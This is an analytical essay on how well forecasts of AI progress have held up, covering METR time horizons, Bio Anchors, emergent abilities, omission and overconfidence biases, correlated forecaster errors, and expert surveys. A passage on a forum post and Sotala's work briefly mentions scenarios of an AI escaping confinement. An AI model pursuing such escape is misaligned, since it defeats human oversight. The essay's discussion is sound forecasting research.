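Revenue forecasts for 2025 were too low because they started from an outdated figure and forecasters underestimated growth. The survey gave respondents a combined annualised revenue of $4.7 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, or 3.4 times as much. The real figure at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion, and it grew 4.8-fold to $30.4 billion. With the right starting figure, the same forecast growth rate would have given about $22 billion, so the two errors were about equally large.

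Small differences in slope matter more over longer periods. METR's time horizon is a good example because forecasters usually describe its growth by a doubling time. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate, which falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon at 80% success is several times shorter.

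*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the 50% horizon, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. From 2024 the doubling time was closer to four months. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours if it doubled every seven months, and to 64 hours if it doubled every four.

Other measures also began rising faster at about that time. Epoch AI found that the best models' scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering.

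Forecasting halfway between the old trend and the new one, as Todd did in early 2025, was sensible when there were few data points from after the change. But averaging the two trends tends to underestimate growth. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time gives 11-fold growth and a four-month doubling time gives 64-fold. If the two are equally likely, the average outcome is about 37-fold growth, while a doubling time halfway between them, five and a half months, gives only 21-fold.

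A single number in the middle also hides the uncertainty, because growth of about 21-fold would surprise people who believe in either trend. Forecasters do better to give both scenarios with a probability for each, and to update those probabilities as new results come in. Todd thinks he also put too little weight on a further speed-up, which could come from AI doing more of the research on AI. By the end of 2025 he had moved to the faster trend. His forecast of a six-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, about twice what most others expected, looked on track in October.

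### A good model with one bad input

Forecasters can avoid relying on a single trend by modelling the drivers of progress and projecting each one separately. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report. It compared the amount of computation needed to train a human-level AI with the amount developers could afford each year.

Nobody knew how much computation human-level AI would need, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then combined projections of spending, the price of computation and algorithmic progress (methods that do the same job with less computation) into a projection of "effective compute". The model's central estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was in the 2050s.

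*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post-mortem on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the structure of Cotra's model held up well. AI has improved mainly through more computation, as she assumed, and her estimates of spending and price were close. But she estimated algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, and Epoch AI later estimated it at about 200%. Over five years, each unit of computation becomes 3.7 times as useful at the first rate and 243 times as useful at the second.

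Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 70% a year. She then assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because researchers could work directly on an image benchmark but not on a system that didn't yet exist. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and that it is slower on easy ones, where people have already made the simple improvements. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, so Cotra should have adjusted the rate up instead of down.

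She had warned readers about this. Of the model's four main parts, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and she said she had done very little research on it. Tom Davidson's 2023 version added the possibility of AI improving itself, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043, but its estimate of algorithmic progress was also far too low.

Newer forecasts have replaced the date in the 2050s, but no outcome has yet refuted it. Astral Codex Ten gives the current range of opinion as the late 2020s to the 2040s. The error in algorithmic progress is firmer evidence because researchers have measured that progress. It also shows that a detailed model can get most of its parts right and still be off by decades, because it multiplies them together.

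### Sudden jumps

All these methods assume that progress continues without sudden jumps. AI Impacts, a research group, searched the history of technology for exceptions. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each suddenly moved some measure of technology more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. They include the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per kilogram, and the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858, measured by how fast a message could cross the ocean.

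The ten events show that very large jumps happen, but they don't show how likely one is in any particular technology. AI Impacts searched for likely cases, so its list contains far more jumps than a random sample of technologies would. Whether a technology shows a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar.

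Some apparent jumps in AI have turned out to be progress that came early. o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, a gain of 2.7 in log-odds in about a month. Over the next year, the record rose by only another 0.75. Even allowing for OpenAI's more generous test, a forecaster who extended that month's pace would have predicted far too high a score for the summer.

A longer-running dispute is over whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some arithmetic problems, scores stayed close to zero over a wide range of model sizes, then rose steeply. Nobody could have predicted such a rise by extending the small models' results.

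Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from the scoring. More than 92% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tests occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. When the researchers gave partial credit on arithmetic, the same models improved smoothly.

Suppose an answer has ten parts and a model must get all of them right. If it gets each part right 50% of the time, it almost never gets the whole answer right. At 80% it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. A sharp rise in the score may therefore reflect steady growth in the underlying ability.

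A measure that improves smoothly helps forecasters only if someone thought to track it beforehand and knows how it relates to the result that matters. Users often need the whole answer to be right, and a program with one wrong line may be useless. FrontierMath also gives no partial credit.

Later work has also found jumps that better scoring doesn't remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

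Forecasters may still get some warning of such thresholds. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues found that when they gave small models extra training on a task, the ability appeared at a smaller scale. By tracking how that point moved with more training data, they could in the best cases predict an ability that would appear in models trained with four times as much computation. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown about 3.6-fold a year, so a fourfold increase gives roughly a year's notice.

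## Outcomes left off the list, and questions nobody asks

Forecasters can use small models to anticipate a new ability a year ahead only if someone already has a test for it. Many important events, such as a new law or a scandal, don't follow any trend. For these, forecasters usually list the outcomes they can think of, give each a probability, and leave some probability for "something else".

The last entry is the weak point because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities and underestimate how likely the missed ones are. Psychologists measured this underestimation in the 1970s by asking people about cars.

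### The car that wouldn't start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) borrowed a diagram that engineers use to work out how a complex system such as a nuclear reactor could fail. A fault tree has the failure at the top and a branch below it for each type of cause. The paper's tree was for a car that fails to start, and one version had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems".

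The researchers asked experienced mechanics to imagine 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and to say how many belonged on each branch of the diagram. A second group of mechanics did the same with three branches missing. Removing branches doesn't change why cars fail, so the cases from the missing branches should all have moved to "all other problems", but that category grew by only half that amount. People who weren't mechanics did much worse.

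Suppose the three missing branches account for 40 cases in 100, and "all other" for 8. Once those branches are removed, "all other" should rise to 48. If people move only half of the missing cases there, it rises to 28, and the other 20 cases end up on the remaining branches. Leaving an outcome off the list therefore makes the listed ones look more likely than they are.

In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but even they did not adjust fully for what was missing.

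Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The missing causes may not come to mind. People may be unsure where a cause belongs and file it under a branch they can see. Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Such trust is reasonable when a good engineer drew the diagram, but it could do harm in AI forecasting. Someone who receives a survey from a respected institute may well assume that its questions cover what matters.

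Cars are also an easy case, because mechanics have seen most of the ways a car can fail. Nobody has seen most of the ways the next decade of AI could go, so it would be surprising if AI forecasters did better than the mechanics.

### Why naming a reason makes it seem likelier

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. When someone weighs a hypothesis A against an alternative B, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

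P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting A into named parts usually raises its support, because each part reminds people of evidence that the general description didn't:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

People think someone is more likely to have died of "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than of "natural causes", although the two mean the same thing.

Suppose a forecaster is judging whether AI will be doing most AI research by 2030. "It will" has a support of 6 and "it won't" has a support of 2, so the forecaster puts the probability that it won't at 2/8, or 25%. A colleague then asks about particular reasons why it might not happen.

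| Reason | Support |
|---|---|
| Chips or electricity run short | 1.5 |
| Governments restrict training | 1 |
| Models stop getting better at research | 1 |
| Something else | 0.5 |
| Total | 4 |

The forecaster now puts the probability that it won't happen at 4/10, or 40%, despite having learned nothing new about AI. If the colleague had instead asked how it could happen, and raised the support for "it will" from 6 to 9, the probability would have dropped to 2/11, or 18%.

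A longer list is therefore not necessarily better. The theory describes how people judge, so we can't use it to determine whether 18%, 25% or 40% is closest to the truth. Sceptics and enthusiasts can each move a forecast their way just by describing their own side in more detail, so a forecaster who breaks down one side should break down the other too.

Tversky and Koehler also found that the effect is stronger for probabilities than for frequencies. The mechanics estimated frequencies, as cases out of 100, so forecasters who state a probability for a single event may be affected more.

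The wording of a question can sway superforecasters too. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a survey of 78 of them that the organisers ran after the 2022 tournament. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. For the same growth by 2100, the median was 3%, even though thirty more years can't make it less likely. Perhaps the words "transformative AI" brought more reasons to mind than the growth figure alone. The gap is small, though, and the survey offered no reward for accuracy.

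### Which questions a tournament can ask

A question in a forecasting tournament needs wording that everyone reads the same way, a date, and a source that will settle the answer, so organisers can't ask "What will matter most in AI next year?" Murphy and colleagues write these conditions out in advance for the expert panel, whose pay depends partly on accuracy, but they still had to drop a question about AI use in school lessons because so many people misread it. Surveys also have to be short. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each one, so adding a question about something strange means leaving out one about something people already follow.

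These requirements favour questions about things that somebody already measures. A benchmark, for example, has past scores and a website that will publish the next one. The panel's early surveys also included questions about AI's share of American electricity use (the median expert expected 7% by 2030), the share of work hours in which people use generative AI (18%) and the share of ride-hailing trips in driverless cars (20%).

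The data used to settle a forecasting question doesn't always measure what people care about. The panel forecast global private investment in AI, as reported by Our World in Data, and the median expert expected it to rise from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030. Those figures probably leave out much of what listed companies invest, along with research inside companies, chip-making and data centres, so a huge boom in data centres could leave the answer almost unchanged.

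The source can also change. Panellists forecasting AI's share of work hours saw a starting figure of 2%, taken from an economics paper whose later version implies about 4.1%. Their forecast of 18% was nine times the original figure but is about four times the revised one.

Where no measure exists, organisers have to build one. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, within 100 hours of play. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among nine AI experts. The four tests are clear enough, but an AI that could do most office work would not count if nobody had taught it the game.

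Another question in the tournament was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would do so by 2030. Whether he has affirmed it is much easier to check than whether it exists, but only because he has to make the difficult judgment.

Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, has described this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explain that the questions policymakers care about most may take decades to resolve, while they may learn little from those that resolve quickly. Critics have called the early tournaments games of trivial pursuit. The paper proposes asking both questions that organisers can score strictly and questions that plainly matter but are hard to score.

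It also suggests linking the two kinds in a conditional tree. The forecaster starts from a distant outcome and looks for nearer events that would change its probability. In the paper's made-up example, the chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030 and 10% if it doesn't. A Boston Red Sox win in the 2030 World Series wouldn't change that chance, so a question about it is no use here, however precisely it resolves.

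Karger and colleagues compare such questions by dividing the gap between the average forecasts on the two branches by how much forecasters disagree within each branch. A good question has a large gap and little disagreement, and it concerns something that might happen. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of a wider nuclear war but is very unlikely. A deadly naval skirmish in the South China Sea is far more likely but would barely change that risk. The most informative questions concern events that fall between these two in both likelihood and effect.

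In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with ways to find better questions, including conditional trees about AI. Under this method, a question scores well only if forecasters already believe that its answer would change their minds, so the score is more useful for ranking proposed questions than for finding one that nobody has thought of. Karger and colleagues accept a version of this point, acknowledging that they have no objective way to check whether the people choosing early warning signs "from the vast universe of possibilities" are choosing well.

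### Five developments, and whether anyone had asked

How much this matters depends on what the lists missed. The table compares five developments of 2025 and 2026 with the AI questions in the main published results of the 2022 tournament and the expert panel. "Nearby" means a question covered something similar, but the event itself would not have resolved it.

| Development | 2022 tournament | Expert panel |
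|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad, July 2025 | Asked | Nearby: FrontierMath scores |
| Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, January 2026 | No match | No match |
| A three-hour time horizon at 80% success, May 2026 | Nearby: date of "advanced AI" | Asked |
| US suspension of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, June 2026 | No match | Nearby: limits on a model's first public release |
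| AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Nearby: olympiad gold | Asked, for 2040 |

Finding no match doesn't mean that nobody asked, because a tournament question that received little attention may have come closer. Another person's choice of five events would also give a different count.

Even so, in all three direct matches, somebody outside the tournament had already defined what would count as success. An olympiad has a medal threshold, METR publishes its time horizons, and the Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000.

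Question lists also go out of date. The 2022 tournament could include questions about programming in general, but not about the measures people would argue over four years later. FrontierMath appeared in late 2024, and METR's time horizon followed in 2025.

Forecasters can ask about an event without expecting it soon. The median panellist gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. The proof came little more than a year after the survey. If the 60% is spread over the whole period at a constant risk, the chance by November 2026 was only about 7%, which makes the surprisal 3.8 bits. The panellists may have had a different spread in mind, but scoring the proof only against the 2040 deadline gives 0.7 bits, which leaves out most of the surprise about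 timing.

The American suspension is the most awkward case, because only a technicality put it outside the panel's question. Anyone who used the 25% forecast to prepare would have been thinking about the right kind of event, but the suspension doesn't appear in the scores.

Moltbook is the only one of the five with no counterpart in either set. The closest forecast that Murphy and colleagues highlight from the panel's first three surveys is about AI companionship, which the median expert expected 15% of adults to use daily by 2030. That question is about people talking to software. Moltbook is a network of agents apparently talking to one another, and it's hard to see which existing statistic would have led anyone to think of it.

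### Hindsight

After an event, people tend to forget that they hadn't expected it. In 1975 Fischhoff, the first author of the fault-tree study, published an experiment in which people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war. Those who were told how it ended rated that ending as more likely than other readers did, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know. In a related study, people estimated the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities to the things that happened than they really had.

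This hindsight bias does the most harm when nobody asked about an event beforehand. Superforecasters can't claim that they expected olympiad gold, because their 2.3% forecast is on record. No such figure exists for Moltbook, so people have to rely on memory. When organisers write the next survey, the last unlisted event seems an obvious one to include, and they can easily treat its earlier omission as a slip. They add a question about it, but that only fills last year's gap.

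Some omissions may have been avoidable. The internet forum post *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* argues this from its writer's own mistakes. The writer hadn't foreseen that ChatGPT would suddenly make AI risk a mainstream political subject, or that companies would routinely connect AI to the internet well before it was superhuman. Early discussions of AI risk had spent much effort on whether a confined AI could escape.

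According to the post, people forecast a narrow measure well but forget that the world will react to it. The writer had made the same mistake with Covid-19, projecting infections without considering that people would stay at home once hospitals filled up. The resulting forecast implied that restaurants would be as busy as ever while hospitals were crowded, which makes no sense. Writing out a scenario in detail might expose such contradictions, because the forecaster has to describe what people are doing as the numbers rise.

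The obvious objection is hindsight bias, which the post also raises. It concedes that few people could have described today's language models before GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. It claims only that at some point between GPT-2 and GPT-3, released in 2020, people could have foreseen a public "ChatGPT moment" as a possibility. Even this modest claim rests on one person's memory of what seemed possible.

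Texts written before the event are better evidence. A commenter pointed out that Sotala and Yampolskiy had argued in 2015 that companies would have financial reasons to keep deploying increasingly capable AI. A 2018 book chapter by Sotala included a diagram in which an AI's escape from confinement was only one route among several, and didn't matter if its owners released it anyway. So at least two people thought of this outcome years ahead.

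A forecaster in 2018 might still not have been able to pick that scenario out from all the others in print, most of which nobody now has a reason to quote. To test that, someone would have to go through a whole set of old predictions and count the failures as well as the successes. Published ideas also don't reach everyone who might use them. One reader replied that they had bought the book when it came out and read much of it, but had never noticed the chapter.

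## Narrow intervals, shared errors and slow updating

Forecasters can be wrong even when they ask the right question and list every possible outcome. They often give ranges that are too narrow. They also tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging their forecasts helps less than it should. The evidence that they are slow to change their minds is much weaker, though many people think they are.

### Ranges that leave out the answer

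In 1969 Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard students to estimate quantities they were unlikely to know, such as the number of foreign cars imported into the United States. They had to give ranges they were 98% sure contained the answer. About 2% of the answers should have fallen outside, but about 43% did. Another group gave ranges they were 99.9% sure of, and about 40% of the answers fell outside. Training helped a little. After the researchers scored a new group's answers and explained the problem at length, its misses fell from 34% to 19%.

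If errors follow a bell curve, 98% ranges that miss 43% of the time need to be nearly three times as wide.

People who forecast for a living are no better calibrated than people answering trivia questions. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,000 stock-market forecasts from American finance chiefs over about ten years. Their 80% ranges contained the actual return 36% of the time. The evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because thousands of them covered the same few dozen periods, and one crash could make hundreds of them wrong at once.

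Some forecasts about AI have been shown to be overconfident before anyone knew the answers. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked readers of his website about 30 questions, half of them yes-or-no and half asking for a 90% interval. One interval question asked what share of the other contestants the best AI would beat in a well-known programming contest. Readers could have answered 0% to 100% to be certain of being right, but most gave narrow ranges. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) points out that at most half of them could be right, whatever the result.

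Suppose half the readers say 50% to 75% and the other half say 80% to 95%. These ranges don't overlap, so no result can make more than half the readers right, and bad luck can't be the explanation. Some of the scatter may have come from readers having different contests in mind, since the question didn't name one. But Carlini found the same overconfidence on all the questions, both among people who expect AI to take everyone's job and among people who think it is a fad.

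The best counterexample is the 2016 survey of AI researchers, whose 90% ranges had missed only once when Alexander checked them. But those ranges described the whole group. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that earlier analyses of these surveys averaged the respondents' probabilities, which produces a wide range when respondents disagree, even if each person's own range is narrow. If one researcher is sure that something will happen between 2020 and 2025, and another is sure it will happen between 2030 and 2040, the averaged forecast covers both periods.

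Members of the 2022 group disagreed with one another, but eight milestones still came before the group's 90% ranges began, so hardly any members can have put much probability on such early dates.

### What averaging can't remove

In the 1970s, the researchers Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven leading engineers how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer gave a range with a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. If the engineers were well calibrated and their errors were unrelated, all seven would miss only once in 128 times. One embankment isn't enough to tell whether their ranges were too narrow or they all relied on the same faulty ideas about clay.

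Averaging reduces the errors that differ from one forecaster to the next, but it leaves the errors they share. Suppose each of *n* forecasters makes errors with variance *s*², so that a typical error is about *s*, and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of *r*. If their errors are unrelated, *r* is 0, and if they always make the same error, it is 1. The variance of the average forecast's error is then:

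*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

This follows from the variance of the sum of all *n* errors, which has *n* terms of *s*², one for each forecaster, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the formula. As *n* grows, the formula's second part shrinks towards zero, but its first part stays at *r*.

The table shows the typical error of the average, as a share of one forecaster's typical error.

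| Forecasters | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 53% | 74% | 91% |
| 100 | 10% | 46% | 71% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 45% | 71% | 89% |

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.5, averaging a hundred forecasts reduces the typical error only to 71% of a single forecaster's, and adding another 900 makes almost no difference. The crowd's average is about as accurate as the average of two people whose errors are unrelated. Adding one equally skilled forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the crowd's, with a third of the weight, would reduce the error to 58%.

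Agreement among forecasters is also less reassuring than it looks. The spread of their forecasts around the average is typically *s*√(1 − *r*), which falls as the correlation between their errors rises. At a correlation of 0.5, the spread and the average's error are both about 71% of *s*. At 0.8, the spread falls to about 45%, but the average's error rises to about 90%. A survey's margin of error doesn't account for shared errors either, because statisticians calculate it from the spread and the number of respondents.

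Nobody can measure *r* well for AI forecasts yet, because few questions have resolved and many of those depended on the same advances. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, but superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress on all four questions. We would expect this if averaging had removed their individual errors and left a large shared one.

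### Why forecasters share errors

Some shared errors come from shared information. In the 2025 survey, every respondent to the revenue question saw the same outdated starting figure. Forecasters also read one another's forecasts, and language models are trained on them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a question about human extinction from a large survey of AI researchers. The paper warns that the answers are not independent judgments, because they probably echo training data that includes published polls of experts. A chatbot asked for a second opinion on AI may therefore just repeat the experts' views.

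Shared methods also lead to shared errors. Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. This works well for elections and wars, which have long histories. For AI, forecasters have to choose what counts as similar, and if most of them choose the same comparison, such as earlier software, they will be wrong together when AI turns out to be different.

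Forecasters also have reputations to protect, and an extreme forecast that turns out wrong does more damage than a mistake everyone else made too. Aaronson writes in *On being wrong about AI* that when he took GPT-3 seriously, people ridiculed him on his blog and elsewhere and insisted that it was no different from ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. He changed his mind anyway and took a two-year position at OpenAI, so his case shows that this social pressure exists but not how many forecasts it has changed. If many academics who privately believe 20% say 5% in public, polling more of them won't correct the error.

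Company leaders have the opposite incentive, because bold forecasts attract investors and staff. Todd found that their forecasts have been somewhat too optimistic. Averaging their forecasts with those of cautious academics might cancel out some of each group's bias, but the result would depend on how many of each group were in the sample.

### Testing whether people update too slowly

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) offers a way to test whether people change their minds too much or too little. The test uses only the probabilities they gave over time, so the tester doesn't need to know what evidence they saw or how they should have interpreted it.

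The test relies on the rule that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities a forecaster might hold later. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. It measures uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when the forecast *p* is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a consistent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

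The proof takes one line. If a forecast changes from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

Since *q* is equal to *p* on average, the right-hand side averages zero.

In the earlier example, a 30% forecast has a 25% chance of rising to 75% and a 75% chance of falling to 15%. Expected movement is 0.25 × 0.45² + 0.75 × 0.15² = 0.0675. Uncertainty also falls by 0.0675, from 0.21 before the test to 0.1425 on average after it.

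Too little movement suggests that a forecaster is updating slowly. A forecast that rises from 50% to 100% in five equal steps has movement of 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 but removes 0.25 of uncertainty. A single jump from 50% to 100% would have movement of 0.25.

But a consistent forecaster can easily produce the five-step path. Suppose the question is whether AI will get through the next five years without a major stall in progress, and the forecaster starts at 50%. Each year without a stall raises the forecast by ten points, and a stall would send it to zero. Every step is exactly right if the chance of a stall is one in six in the first year, one in seven in the second, and so on to one in ten in the fifth. The forecaster then follows the five-step path half the time. The other half of the time, the forecast falls to zero and movement averages 0.45, so the overall average is 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin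 make the same point with a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe.

A fair test therefore needs many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take 60 of these five-step paths. The test also requires independent paths, and 60 forecasts about AI progress are not independent of each other.

The test can also mislead when forecasts start low, as many AI forecasts do. If a forecast climbs from 10% to 90% in eight equal steps, its movement is 0.08 and its uncertainty is the same at the end as at the start. The test counts this as slightly too much movement, even if the forecaster could have predicted every step. Augenblick and Rabin say that other tests are better at detecting drift towards one outcome. The simplest checks whether the changes keep going in the same direction.

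Between 2011 and 2014, more than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. By one test of updating, their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Prices on a sports-betting exchange moved by about the right amount. In laboratory experiments, which mostly give people strong evidence, people usually update too little. These results don't settle whether people forecasting AI update too much or too little, so their forecasts have to be checked directly.

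### Four surveys and a prediction platform

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers four times when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The Hungarian news site Portfolio lists the year by which each group gave this a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
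| Late 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) implies a date of 2060 for the 2022 survey, a trivial difference. The forecast date for automating every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in late 2024.

The movement test can't be used on these dates because they aren't probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that even wild jumps in a forecaster's expected values don't prove inconsistency unless we know how uncertain the forecaster was. All three changes went in the same direction, but that is only weak grounds for suspicion, since three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four.

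The timing of the changes makes slow updating look even less likely. The date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, but researchers had little reason to change it. As far as anyone could check, the 2016 group's shorter-term forecasts were turning out about right. Then ChatGPT reached milestones within months that the 2022 group had expected to take years. A jump of 12 years was a reasonable response to being so wrong. The late-2024 group had probably still not moved far enough, since it also expected AI not to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054.

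Each survey also had a different set of respondents. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in the early surveys and from six conferences and journals starting in 2023, which might account for some of that year's jump. It wrote to about 20,000 people in 2023, and 15% took part. Portfolio reports a response rate of 10% in late 2024.

A low response rate does the most harm when the people who answer have different views from those who don't. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague and paying people about $50 to take part. It also compared respondents with non-respondents in 2023 and found that women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were somewhat less likely to answer, and those who did expected human-level AI sooner than other respondents. Researchers at the leading AI companies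 are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and journals the survey draws on. If company researchers also expect faster progress, having too few of them and too few people who studied in Asia makes the survey's dates too late.

The wording of the question matters even more. In 2023, half the respondents gave the number of years until machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their median was 20 years, or 2043. The other half gave the chance that this would happen within a set number of years, and their median reached 50% at 40 years, or 2063. That gap is slightly larger than the change between the 2016 and 2024 surveys. AI Impacts has kept its wording almost the same each time, so wording can't explain why the dates moved between surveys, but the effect of wording makes any single date hard to trust. When Adamczewski combined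 the 2023 answers about tasks with those about occupations, the date became 2073. The researchers also disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1% and another quarter putting it above 60%.

Metaculus has a more continuous record. Its users' median date for the first general AI system moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2031 by early 2025, then to about 2033 later that year. Some of this movement may come from new users joining.

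### Updates people can see coming

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, argues in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that people can often tell in advance which way their beliefs about AI will move. Someone may think an AI catastrophe is unlikely, yet admit that they would be much more worried if they saw the kind of system they expect to exist in ten years. If they expect that system, they should be more worried now. Carlsmith thinks people don't adjust early because an abstract argument feels less real than a working machine.

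Under the averaging rule, someone who gives an event a 10% chance can give at most a 20% chance to ever raising that forecast to 50%, since 20% of 50% is already 10%. Anyone who thinks they will probably raise their forecast to 50% should already be forecasting at least 25%.

The expert panel's answers in spring 2026 may contain an update of this kind. According to the figures in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to double about every seven months until the end of 2026. Reaching eight hours would then take only about one and a quarter more doublings, but the median expert didn't expect that until 2030. This implies that each doubling after 2026 would take roughly two and a half to three years. Superforecasters, who gave a date of 2028, expected a much milder slowdown.

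The experts may have had good reasons to expect progress to slow so sharply, such as a shortage of chips. Or they may have updated their forecasts for the next few months without revising their older ideas about 2030. If so, another year of fast progress would make them bring the date forward, and they should have been able to predict that change.

The main objection to Carlsmith's argument is that some forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. Metaculus users did so in 2025, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, pushed its dates back, then brought them sharply forward in November 2026. Forecasters who could predict their next update would not keep changing direction. Slow updating is therefore a more plausible criticism of broad expert panels than of people who follow AI closely, who may instead react too strongly to each new model.

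## Information outsiders lack, and forecasts that change events

Outside forecasters can't update on the best models because they don't see them. AI companies use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and never release some of them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. The public learned of them on 5 November.

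### Models the public hasn't seen

A constant delay in what outsiders learn does limited harm to their forecasts. Suppose the time horizon of AI doubles every four months and outsiders see each model six months late. They underestimate today's horizon by a factor of 2.8, but they get the growth rate right, and anyone who knows about the delay can correct for it.

A growing delay between building a model and releasing it distorts the trend outsiders see. Suppose a company makes two years' worth of progress in one year, while its delay grows from nothing to six months. Its best public model at the end of that year is the one it had halfway through, which reflects one ordinary year's worth of progress. Outsiders would conclude that the pace of progress hadn't changed.

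Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models to a graph of its public ones raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier one. As the newsletter writer thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise the old pace. That reading is hard to keep when the unreleased models are included.

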